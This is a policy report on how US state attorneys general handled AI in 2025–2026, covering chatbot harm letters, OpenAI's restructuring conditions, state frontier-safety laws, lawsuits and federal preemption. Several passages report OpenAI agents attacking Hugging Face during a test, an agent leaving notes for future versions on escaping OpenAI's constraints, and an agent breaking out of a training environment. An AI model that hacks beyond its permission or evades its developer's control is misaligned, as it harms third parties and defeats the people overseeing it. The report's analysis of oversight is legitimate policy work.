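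The evidence that the conditions helped California investigate is slightly stronger. Bonta's staff already met regularly with OpenAI's senior managers, which may explain how his office became involved so early. OpenAI also told his office about the 80 incidents, though possibly in response to the investigation. California was the first state to sue over the attacks, but that may be because it is OpenAI's home state and has a large attorney general's office and its own consumer protection law.

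Alabama's subpoena is the best evidence that a state could investigate without the conditions. Alabama had no memorandum and no scheduled meetings, but it issued its subpoena more than a month before California did. California also had to use a subpoena to seek documents, and it says it received little in response.

The lawsuit could still reveal more about the committee than the memorandum has. Because the Foundation is a defendant, California can seek the committee's minutes and its correspondence with managers, and question its members under oath about when they learned of the June alert. Ho expects this evidence-gathering could produce a fuller account of what happened. If OpenAI settles first, the public may never see those records unless California insists on publishing them.

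## Did attorneys general take up catastrophic risk or only harm to users?

In 2025 attorneys general concentrated on harm to people who used chatbots. Only California's and Delaware's agreements with OpenAI went much further, by protecting a committee's power to hold back any dangerous model. Many more offices turned to catastrophic risk after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-October, attorneys general had told OpenAI to stop a type of test, urged Congress to regulate AI development, and asked a judge to halt work on new models.

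### The harms named in 2025

| Document | Harm named | People to be protected | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Meta, 27 May | Sexual role-play by Meta's assistant | Minors | Answers about the assistant's guardrails |
| Letter to 13 companies, 25 August | Sexualised conversations, with mentions of suicide and violence | Children | More care for children, under threat of legal action |
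| California and Delaware's letter to OpenAI, 5 September | Deaths linked to chatbots | Users, especially children and teenagers | Safer products, while the two states reviewed the restructuring |
| California memorandum and Delaware statement, 27–28 October | Safety and security risks, left undefined | All of humanity, through OpenAI's mission, and teenagers in particular | A committee that can halt releases, and directors who ignore profit in safety decisions |
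| Letter to Congress, 25 November | Risks of AI in general | State residents, especially children | No federal block on state AI laws |
| Letter to 13 companies, 9 December | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | Users of all ages and people around them, including children | 16 safeguards for training, testing, management and products |

Children or teenagers appear in every row. The November letter was about the states' power to pass AI laws of any kind, but the attorneys general still singled out risks "especially to children", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress* (2025).

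The deaths in the December letter were not examples of catastrophic risk, although Bonifield's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI* reports that the letter called AI "a danger to the public". Each death followed one person's conversations with a chatbot, and every victim was the user except a woman killed in Connecticut.

Some of the safeguards that the attorneys general requested in December to address harms to users would also help against catastrophic risk, though the officials made little argument about that risk. An outside group that tests a model before release can look for hacking skills as well as flattery, and an employee who is protected from retaliation can report either.

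The October agreements came closest to addressing danger to the public at large. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release because of any safety risk, including the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. But the power came from charity law and applied to one company, and the California memorandum doesn't mention any particular catastrophe the committee should prevent.

### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

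State legislators dealt with the subject more directly. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

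- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime for a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million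 per violation.

OpenAI may not have had to report the July attack under this law. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no estimate of the damage has come near $1 billion. The closest category of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking but not an escape, so lawyers could argue either way. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

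New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. The largest developers must publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to anything OpenAI did in July. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors could be especially useful to attorneys general, whose offices mostly lack staff who can test a frontier model.

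No attorney general appears to have announced a case under any of the three laws by early December 2026. Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026) cites a Politico report that California was speeding up its use of its new AI safety laws in September. But when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, his two claims were public nuisance and unfair competition (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The unfair competition claim could include a violation of SB 53, because California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, but the allegations the press reported concern weak safeguards and misleading assurances.

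The legislators who wrote the three laws did not think the laws were enough. On 4 September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged AI companies to negotiate a common pace of development, with outsiders checking that each company kept to it. The legislators expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act.

### The tests that 15 states told OpenAI to stop

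On 3 August 2026, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 13 days after the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Six came from the South (Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas), five from the Midwest (Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska), three from the West (Idaho, Montana and Utah) and one from Pennsylvania.

In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from internal evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had used the second phrase to describe the July test. In such tests, the company tells a model to break into computer systems through a series of difficult steps. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop until it showed that it could run them "in a controlled and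 responsible way", but they did not explain what proof they would accept.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes this more narrowly, as a demand to stop the tests that led to the hack. The letter itself covers every internal test of the same kind, but not training, the release of new models or other safety tests, and it applies only to OpenAI.

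Stopping the tests would also have a drawback, because companies use them to find out whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack before anyone outside gets access to it. If OpenAI stopped testing but continued training, its next model might be just as good at hacking, and the company would know less about it. A demand to suspend training until the tests were secure would have avoided this problem, but it would have been much harder to justify under consumer protection law.

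The attorneys general also told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material and to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity. One category concerned a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Alignment researchers have long worried about this kind of behaviour. Unlike the coalition letters of 2025, which were about what chatbots told people, this letter was about a system that might be working against its developer.

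OpenAI does not appear to have publicly accepted the request. In late September it paused all training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, which would cover most hacking tests of those models. But the pause followed a different incident, in which an agent got out of a training environment and reached a public chatbot.

### Alabama's subpoena

Three weeks after the letter, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced that he had issued a subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an ordinary consumer protection law. He called the attack an "AI lab leak" and said it showed that people's worst fears about AI were "not just theoretical".

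Alabama Attorney General Marshall's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests. He asked for a list of every system OpenAI's agents had accessed, a detailed description of the safeguards around the test, and everything the company had on the unreleased model. He also asked about any other break-ins by its agents and about all past or current tests of advanced hacking. His request about losses sought documents showing the harm to "any person", not only those in Alabama.

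Two of the requests go further than the August letter's demand to preserve documents. They require OpenAI to identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the documents about each concern. This would give Marshall a list of potential witnesses. It could also discourage employees from raising concerns internally, since they may not want the company to give their names to a state government.

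The subpoena defines OpenAI to include the OpenAI Foundation and its board members, and one request covers any "oversight" of the safety of evaluations. That request therefore seems to cover records of the Safety and Security Committee's work on testing. Those records could show whether the committee knew how the company was testing its models. Neither side appears to have disclosed what OpenAI handed over.

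Alabama's grounds for a lawsuit are less clear. The best-known victim was another company, and a deceptive trade practices case would normally require a misleading statement to consumers. If OpenAI had assured Alabamians that it tested its models securely, the documents might show that this was false.

### The September letter to Congress

On 24 September, 26 attorneys general published a letter urging Congress to regulate AI development. Letitia James of New York led the group, which came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. (ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives a lower count, while EFE's *Veinticinco estados de EE. UU. instan al Congreso* counts 25 states but lists 24.)

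The attorneys general warned that unchecked AI development threatened the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They wanted federal oversight of safety tests, led by experts in model safety and based on consistent benchmarks. They also wanted the government to lead the response to incidents and publish its findings. Within companies, they wanted experienced leaders to make critical safety decisions without having to maximise profit. California and Delaware had already obtained a similar rule from OpenAI, and the December letter had asked 13 companies to separate safety decisions from revenue.

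The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for reaching a goal may learn to take reckless measures to reach it. The December letter had explained sycophancy in much the same way. In both cases, the model learns to do whatever earns the reward, even if its developer wanted something else.

The attorneys general also wrote in the letter that they were trying to hold AI companies accountable under existing state law, but that preventing future disasters urgently required federal oversight.

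### Florida's request to halt new models

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, was less willing to wait for Congress. On 28 September, he filed a motion in his existing lawsuit against OpenAI, asking for a temporary order to stop the company from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. The order would cover all of OpenAI's models, including harmless ones, whereas the August letter had targeted one type of test.

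Much of Uthmeier's evidence came from OpenAI's own leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that he quoted board member Paul Christiano on the risk of losing control of AI, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who had written that "broader interventions are required". Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Uthmeier argued that the company was asking the government to "tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, and that Florida was answering its "cry for help" (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)).

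These statements are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed the danger was real, but weaker evidence that a Florida judge should decide what to do about it. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for "the entire AI industry" and that it had already paused training of its most capable models. The pause came three days before the motion, so the motion did not cause it. The pause made an emergency order look less urgent, though Florida could answer that OpenAI would decide when to resume.

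No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December. To get a temporary injunction, a plaintiff usually has to show that it is likely to win the case and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Florida's original claims are mostly about how ChatGPT affects people in the state. Judges generally fit an order to the alleged wrong, and a halt to all new models goes far beyond misleading advertisements or missing age checks. The law Florida relies on provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could control work outside Florida.

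Florida's idea soon appeared in other cases. Eight states filed lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, and some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company could demonstrate that they were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The complaints were otherwise mainly about what ChatGPT does to its users. No accepted test can demonstrate that a model is aligned, so a judge who took the condition literally would be ordering an indefinite ban. A judge might also struggle to decide what counts as self-improvement, because engineers already use AI models to write code for the next ones.

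### Did the work on chatbots prepare them?

The change in 2026 may have happened because work on chatbots had given attorneys general the knowledge, staff and contacts to act on wider risks. Or the attack on Hugging Face may have alarmed them enough to act even without that work.

Thirty-eight states signed the August letter to OpenAI or the September letter to Congress, but only Oklahoma signed both. The signatures do not show the pattern one might expect if the first explanation were right, in which the states most involved in 2025 were also the most active in 2026.

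| Letters to the industry in August and December 2025 | States | Signed at least one of the two 2026 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Signed both | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Signed one or neither | 17 | 14 (82%) |

Leading a letter in 2025 also made no visible difference to whether a state signed one in 2026. Attorneys general from eight states led the two industry letters of 2025, and six of those states (75%) signed a 2026 letter, compared with 76% of states nationally. Tennessee and West Virginia did not sign, though West Virginia sued OpenAI in October. Texas, Kansas and Wisconsin signed neither industry letter in 2025, but all three signed a letter in 2026.

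This comparison is crude because nearly every state had signed something in 2025, and a signature takes little work. Texas was running its own investigation, so it did not need the coalition to learn about chatbots. Still, the signatures suggest that an attorney general could become worried about OpenAI's agents without having joined the earlier campaign.

The timing also supports the second explanation. The August letter came less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and it contains nothing about chatbots or children. Before July, only a few offices had looked beyond harm to users. California and Delaware had done so through charity law, and Feedbagel's *California and Delaware Attorneys General Investigate OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns* lists an earlier Florida investigation of OpenAI that cited national security.

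The lawsuits are better evidence for the first explanation. Uthmeier had sued over ChatGPT in June, so in September he could ask a judge to halt new models without starting a new case. The states that sued in October could likewise add a demand about self-improving models to a complaint they were already writing about chatbots. Several officials also worked on both subjects. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania helped lead the December letter and signed the one to Altman, and Kwame Raoul of Illinois helped lead the first industry letter and joined the appeal to Congress.

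Florida's office was also pursuing other technology companies. In one week in autumn 2026, it asked a judge to restrict children's access to Meta's platforms, won a ruling allowing a social media ban for minors, and sued the messaging platform Discord, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An office this active might have pursued OpenAI over the attack even if it had never investigated a chatbot.

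The attack therefore seems to explain most of the letters and Alabama's subpoena, both of which any state could have issued without earlier experience. The chatbot cases mattered more for the attempts to get a court order, because they gave some states a lawsuit in which to ask for one.

### Can consumer law act before a catastrophe?

One objection to relying on consumer protection law for catastrophic risk is that it usually applies after people have been hurt. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, point out that the eight states sued without waiting for federal AI rules. The states still waited until they had evidence that ChatGPT was harming people. After a catastrophe, penalties or repayments to consumers would be of little use.

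The objection is partly wrong about the law. A state can sue over a false safety claim before anyone is hurt, and the federal test for unfairness covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury. Courts can also order a company to stop a public nuisance while the danger continues, sometimes before any damage has occurred.

But courts are reluctant to stop something that has not yet caused harm, and usually want the harm to be highly probable. That standard is poorly suited to unlikely disasters. Suppose a planned model had a 2% chance of causing an accident that killed 100,000 people. The expected toll would be 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 deaths. That would persuade many safety researchers that the company should not build the model, but a judge who asked whether the accident was probable would have to answer no.

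California's suit avoids some of this difficulty. The state can cite the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 reported incidents as evidence that OpenAI's testing is dangerous now, so the judge does not have to rely on a prediction about future models. According to the Associated Press, Bonta argues that the company's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. If he wins, the court could act well before a catastrophe. This approach depends on smaller failures happening first and on the state finding out about them.

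Under SB 53, Bonta could sue a company that failed to publish its safety plan or follow it, even if no injury had occurred or was likely. But the company writes the plan, so if OpenAI promised very little and kept its promise, he would have much less to enforce.

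## How independent of federal policy were the attorneys general?

The attorneys general worked mostly under consumer protection and charity law, and none of the main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 sought to abolish either. State laws written specifically for AI were much more exposed to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. By autumn 2026 Republican attorneys general had almost stopped signing protests against preemption, but many were suing or investigating OpenAI.

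### Two defeats in Congress

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws in spring 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium to their budget bill. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing laws that specifically target AI, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*. Forty attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in May to drop it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then proposed a version that would have taken funding from states that enforced AI regulations, as Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes preemption.

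The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Attorneys general deserve only part of the credit, because state legislators of both parties had also lobbied against the measure. The vote is also weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption in principle. By September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead".

In November Republicans tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. This time they had open support from President Trump, who declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). On 25 November 36 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject the plan. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025) counted 35 states and the District of Columbia, but the list in the National Association of Attorneys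 General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* has 32 states, the District and three territories. Leaving out the territories, 22 of the signers were Democrats and 11 were Republicans. (A second page from the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) has Nebraska in place of Nevada, probably because someone confused the abbreviations. If it is right, the split was 21 to 12.)

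Republicans from Utah and New Hampshire helped lead the letter with Democrats from New York and North Carolina. Only 11 of the 28 Republican attorneys general then in office signed it, but they publicly opposed preemption when their own party's president was asking for it. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

Phil Weiser of Colorado was the only Democratic state attorney general who did not sign. He set out his own position in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. He thought the best federal framework would preempt the states "in most areas" and let attorneys general enforce the federal standards, but he objected to blocking state laws before Congress had put anything in their place.

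### The executive order of December 2025

The attorneys general's letter to 13 AI companies is dated 9 December, two days before Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Inside Investigator nevertheless presented the letter as a response to the order.

A president cannot repeal a state law. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead gives federal officials a series of tasks:

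- The US Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband funding.
- All agencies must consider denying other grants to states with such laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them while they receive the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
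- The FTC must explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order exempts state child safety laws, as Inside Investigator reported, but only from the draft law for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

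Officials in both parties objected, including California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter December 17 2025* (2025). Weiser told MS NOW that the president had "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*). He promised to sue if the administration withdrew Colorado's funding.

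The Washington Legal Foundation found that, by June 2026, the Justice Department was the only agency that had met its deadline. The Commerce Department's list was the most important missing document, because the broadband penalty and the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding both depend on it.

### The Justice Department joins other people's lawsuits

Pam Bondi, then US Attorney General, created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed three kinds of argument: that a state law is illegal, that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* stresses that creating the task force displaced no state law. The department has to persuade a judge to displace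 one.

As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have sued any state itself. The Justice Department did intervene in a lawsuit that xAI filed against Weiser on 9 April over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law would have required developers to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, education or health care did not discriminate. xAI relied partly on free speech, while the department argued that the law itself authorised discrimination and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*.

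No court ruled on either argument, because Colorado replaced the law in May. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Companies had been pressing Colorado to weaken the law before the Justice Department became involved, so federal pressure may not explain the change. On 1 July, the FTC used the old law as its example when it proposed a policy statement that such laws are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

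In August the department also filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest lets the federal government give a court its views without joining the case. The ban presumably protects adults as well as children, so it is not purely a child safety law, but it deals with the same kind of harm that led attorneys general to write to xAI about Grok in January.

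The White House had more success opposing bills before they became law. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Attorneys general can enforce only the AI laws that legislatures pass, so such pressure limits them too, although it does not affect the general laws they already have.

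### The bill still alive in December 2026

After the two defeats of 2025, Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a more detailed proposal. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use AI.

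The draft combined preemption of state law with federal requirements for the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these developers would have had to hire independent auditors every six months and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation and requires no outside audit. The federal draft might therefore have been stricter for a company than the state law it displaced, provided that federal officials enforced it.

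Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the act would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

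On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the bill from a ceiling on state laws into a floor. State laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. A floor would be hard to apply because a state law can be stricter than the federal law in one way and weaker in another. If a state required faster reports but about fewer kinds of incident, someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

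The table compares the executive order with the two versions of the bill.

| State power | Executive order | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws on developers' safety plans, audits and incident reports | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of funding | Barred from adding obligations | Survive if more protective |
| AI laws on how companies deploy AI and people use it | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of funding | Kept | No reported change |
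| Child safety laws | Exempt only from the draft law for Congress | Kept | No reported change |
| General consumer protection law | Not named as a target | Kept | No reported change |
| Supervision of charities | Not mentioned | Kept, as generally applicable law | No reported change |

The 2025 moratorium would probably also have left consumer protection and charity law alone, since it covered laws that specifically target AI. But an attorney general can use a general law to seek the kind of rule that the FRONTIER Act would stop a legislature from passing. Texas has asked a court to order independent safety reviews of OpenAI's new models. OpenAI could argue that the order would impose a new state obligation on auditing, and Texas could reply that it was enforcing a consumer protection law that the Act preserves. Texas seems to have the better argument, though companies would certainly challenge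 it.

Congress would find it harder to undo the conditions that California and Delaware set for OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI agreed to them, and its certificate of incorporation now includes the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. A ban on new state obligations would not obviously cancel a company's existing promises.

Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress "could get this done this year", according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). That left about six weeks, because unpassed bills expire when the new Congress begins in January. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association asked Congress the same day to handle national risks and leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia took much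 the same position and objected to any three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

### The White House accord

The federal government also dealt directly with the companies that attorneys general were pursuing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent committee of the board review reports on these controls. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

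States had asked for much of this earlier. They demanded independent audits in the December 2025 letter, and California and Delaware had protected the powers of a safety committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. The White House did not necessarily copy the states, because researchers and companies had long discussed the same measures. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies better explain the accord's timing.

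The accord could still help the states. If a company advertises that it follows the accord but leaves out the controls it promised, an attorney general could sue it for deceiving consumers. Such a suit would give a voluntary federal promise some legal force, which the White House did not provide. But the word "monitor" is vague, which would make it easier for a company to defend itself.

### The FTC's subpoenas

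The FTC took a more coercive approach. On 14 October, the day that eight states sued OpenAI, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The demands were part of an investigation it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the FTC also sought marketing materials and planned to question top executives.

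The states moved before the FTC on OpenAI, which Florida, New York and Alabama had each sued or subpoenaed between June and August. The FTC seems to have moved first on Anthropic. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining the company, but no state is known to have subpoenaed it by mid-October. States had also moved first on chatbots in 2025, when Texas and the 44-member coalition acted shortly before the FTC opened its study.

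The federal and state investigations overlap heavily, since all of them concern whether companies misled people about safety. The duplication has some value, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, while many states can. A state case also continues if federal priorities change, which is a realistic possibility. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget considers more interested in promoting the industry than in regulating it. His agency was also investigating AI companies just months after it proposed to override state AI laws.

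The states therefore led on OpenAI and on chatbots, but they did not act entirely independently of federal policy. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September had asked for more federal oversight. Their letter also demanded that Congress leave state laws in place and give state officials full authority to enforce the federal rules, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

### Authority, party and staying power

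The attorneys general's legal authority was largely independent of federal policy. They did not need federal permission to subpoena or sue, and the executive order took away none of their powers. That authority is less secure under AI-specific laws, because the statutes best suited to catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, are also the ones Congress is most likely to replace with federal law.

Their political independence is harder to judge. The table shows the number of signers and plaintiffs from each party. The Democratic counts include the District of Columbia's attorney general.

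| Action | Democrats | Republicans | Territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against preemption, November 2025 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| Letter telling OpenAI to stop a type of test, August 2026 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Letter for federal regulation without preemption, September 2026 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Republican support for the letters to Congress fell from 11 signers to one, Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond. But in the September letter, the coalition also asked for broad federal regulation and international cooperation to slow AI development, and a Republican who opposed preemption might have refused to sign over either request. The parties still cooperated on protecting children. The National Association of Attorneys General announced in November 2026 that 45 of its members had pressed Congress to protect children online. Even if every Democrat and all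 five territorial attorneys general signed, at least 16 of the 45 must have been Republicans.

Republicans loyal to the president also acted against companies. Nine of the 15 Republicans who told OpenAI to stop its tests had not signed the November 2025 letter, including the attorneys general of Texas and Florida. Florida then asked a judge to halt OpenAI's new models while Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development. These officials seem to have distinguished enforcing their own state's consumer law from defending every state's right to write AI rules, which would have meant confronting the White House.

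The elections of November 2026 partly determine how long the states can keep their powers. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, by Lau and colleagues' count, so a broad preemption law looks unlikely after January. But those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so Trump could block a federal minimum standard that left stronger state laws in place. If both sides hold firm, the states will keep their powers because Congress cannot agree.

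Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new attorneys general in Iowa, Kansas and Texas will inherit lawsuits that Republicans filed against OpenAI in October, and they can continue, settle or drop them without federal approval.

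## Why did attorneys general of both parties act, and how did the industry respond?

Attorneys general of both parties could act on AI at little political risk because voters of both parties were worried about it. The attorneys general also regretted having been slow to act on social media, and some hoped to run for higher office. AI companies responded by donating to both parties' campaign groups for attorneys general. In Delaware, a group with financial links to Anthropic campaigned for Kathleen Jennings, who had set conditions on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

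### What voters thought

In September 2025 a Gallup poll found that 80% of US adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if this slowed AI development. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center survey, released that November, in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In an AP-NORC poll that CBS News reported in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stayed under human control.

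These numbers help explain why neither party left the subject to the other. They are weaker evidence about the 2025 letters, because none of the questions mentioned children, chatbots or attorneys general, and Gallup's poll came after the May and August letters. The AP-NORC question was also about the US government, so someone could answer "extremely important" and still oppose state action.

### Lessons from earlier cases

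Attorneys general often compared chatbots with social media. In the August 2025 letter, they promised not to repeat the mistake of acting too late, and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, warned that AI could threaten children in ways "more immediate, more personal, and more dangerous than any prior technology", according to his office. Lawyers in some offices had also learned from suits against Meta and Snap how to argue that a company had misled parents about a product's safety.

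Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University who studies attorneys general, thinks their habit of acting together goes back to the tobacco cases. In Arizona Capitol Times' *Multistate litigation a driving force in federal policy* (2026), he describes today's coalitions as an "investigation and litigation machine" that did not exist 20 years ago. He also argues that attorneys general can choose and pursue their own priorities more freely than governors or legislators. That would help explain why they could act on chatbots while Congress was still holding hearings.

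Cooperation on this scale also makes it easy for attorneys general to take up a new subject together. In August 2025, the month when 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies, 50 jointly asked the US Justice Department to address illegal offshore gambling, according to Law360. The size of the chatbot coalition is therefore poor evidence that its members considered AI an exceptional danger.

Nolette was less hopeful about cooperation between the parties in 2024, when he said that campaign money made attorneys general less likely to leave their "ideological poles", according to ABC News' *Big GOP funders sending millions into Missouri's attorney general primary*. But the same article notes that they had long crossed party lines to protect consumers, as in their suits against the opioid industry. The attorneys general treated chatbots as a consumer problem, which kept the issue in an area where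 the parties still cooperated.

### Ambition and elections

Attorneys general are well placed to seek higher office. At least six were running for governor in 2026, and ten sitting governors had first won the governorship as their terms as attorney general ended, according to WTOP News' *Big money flows into state attorney general races* (2026). Consumer protection can also win votes. In Virginia, Democrat Jay Jones campaigned on fighting predatory lending and "digital exploitation", and he unseated the Republican attorney general in November 2025.

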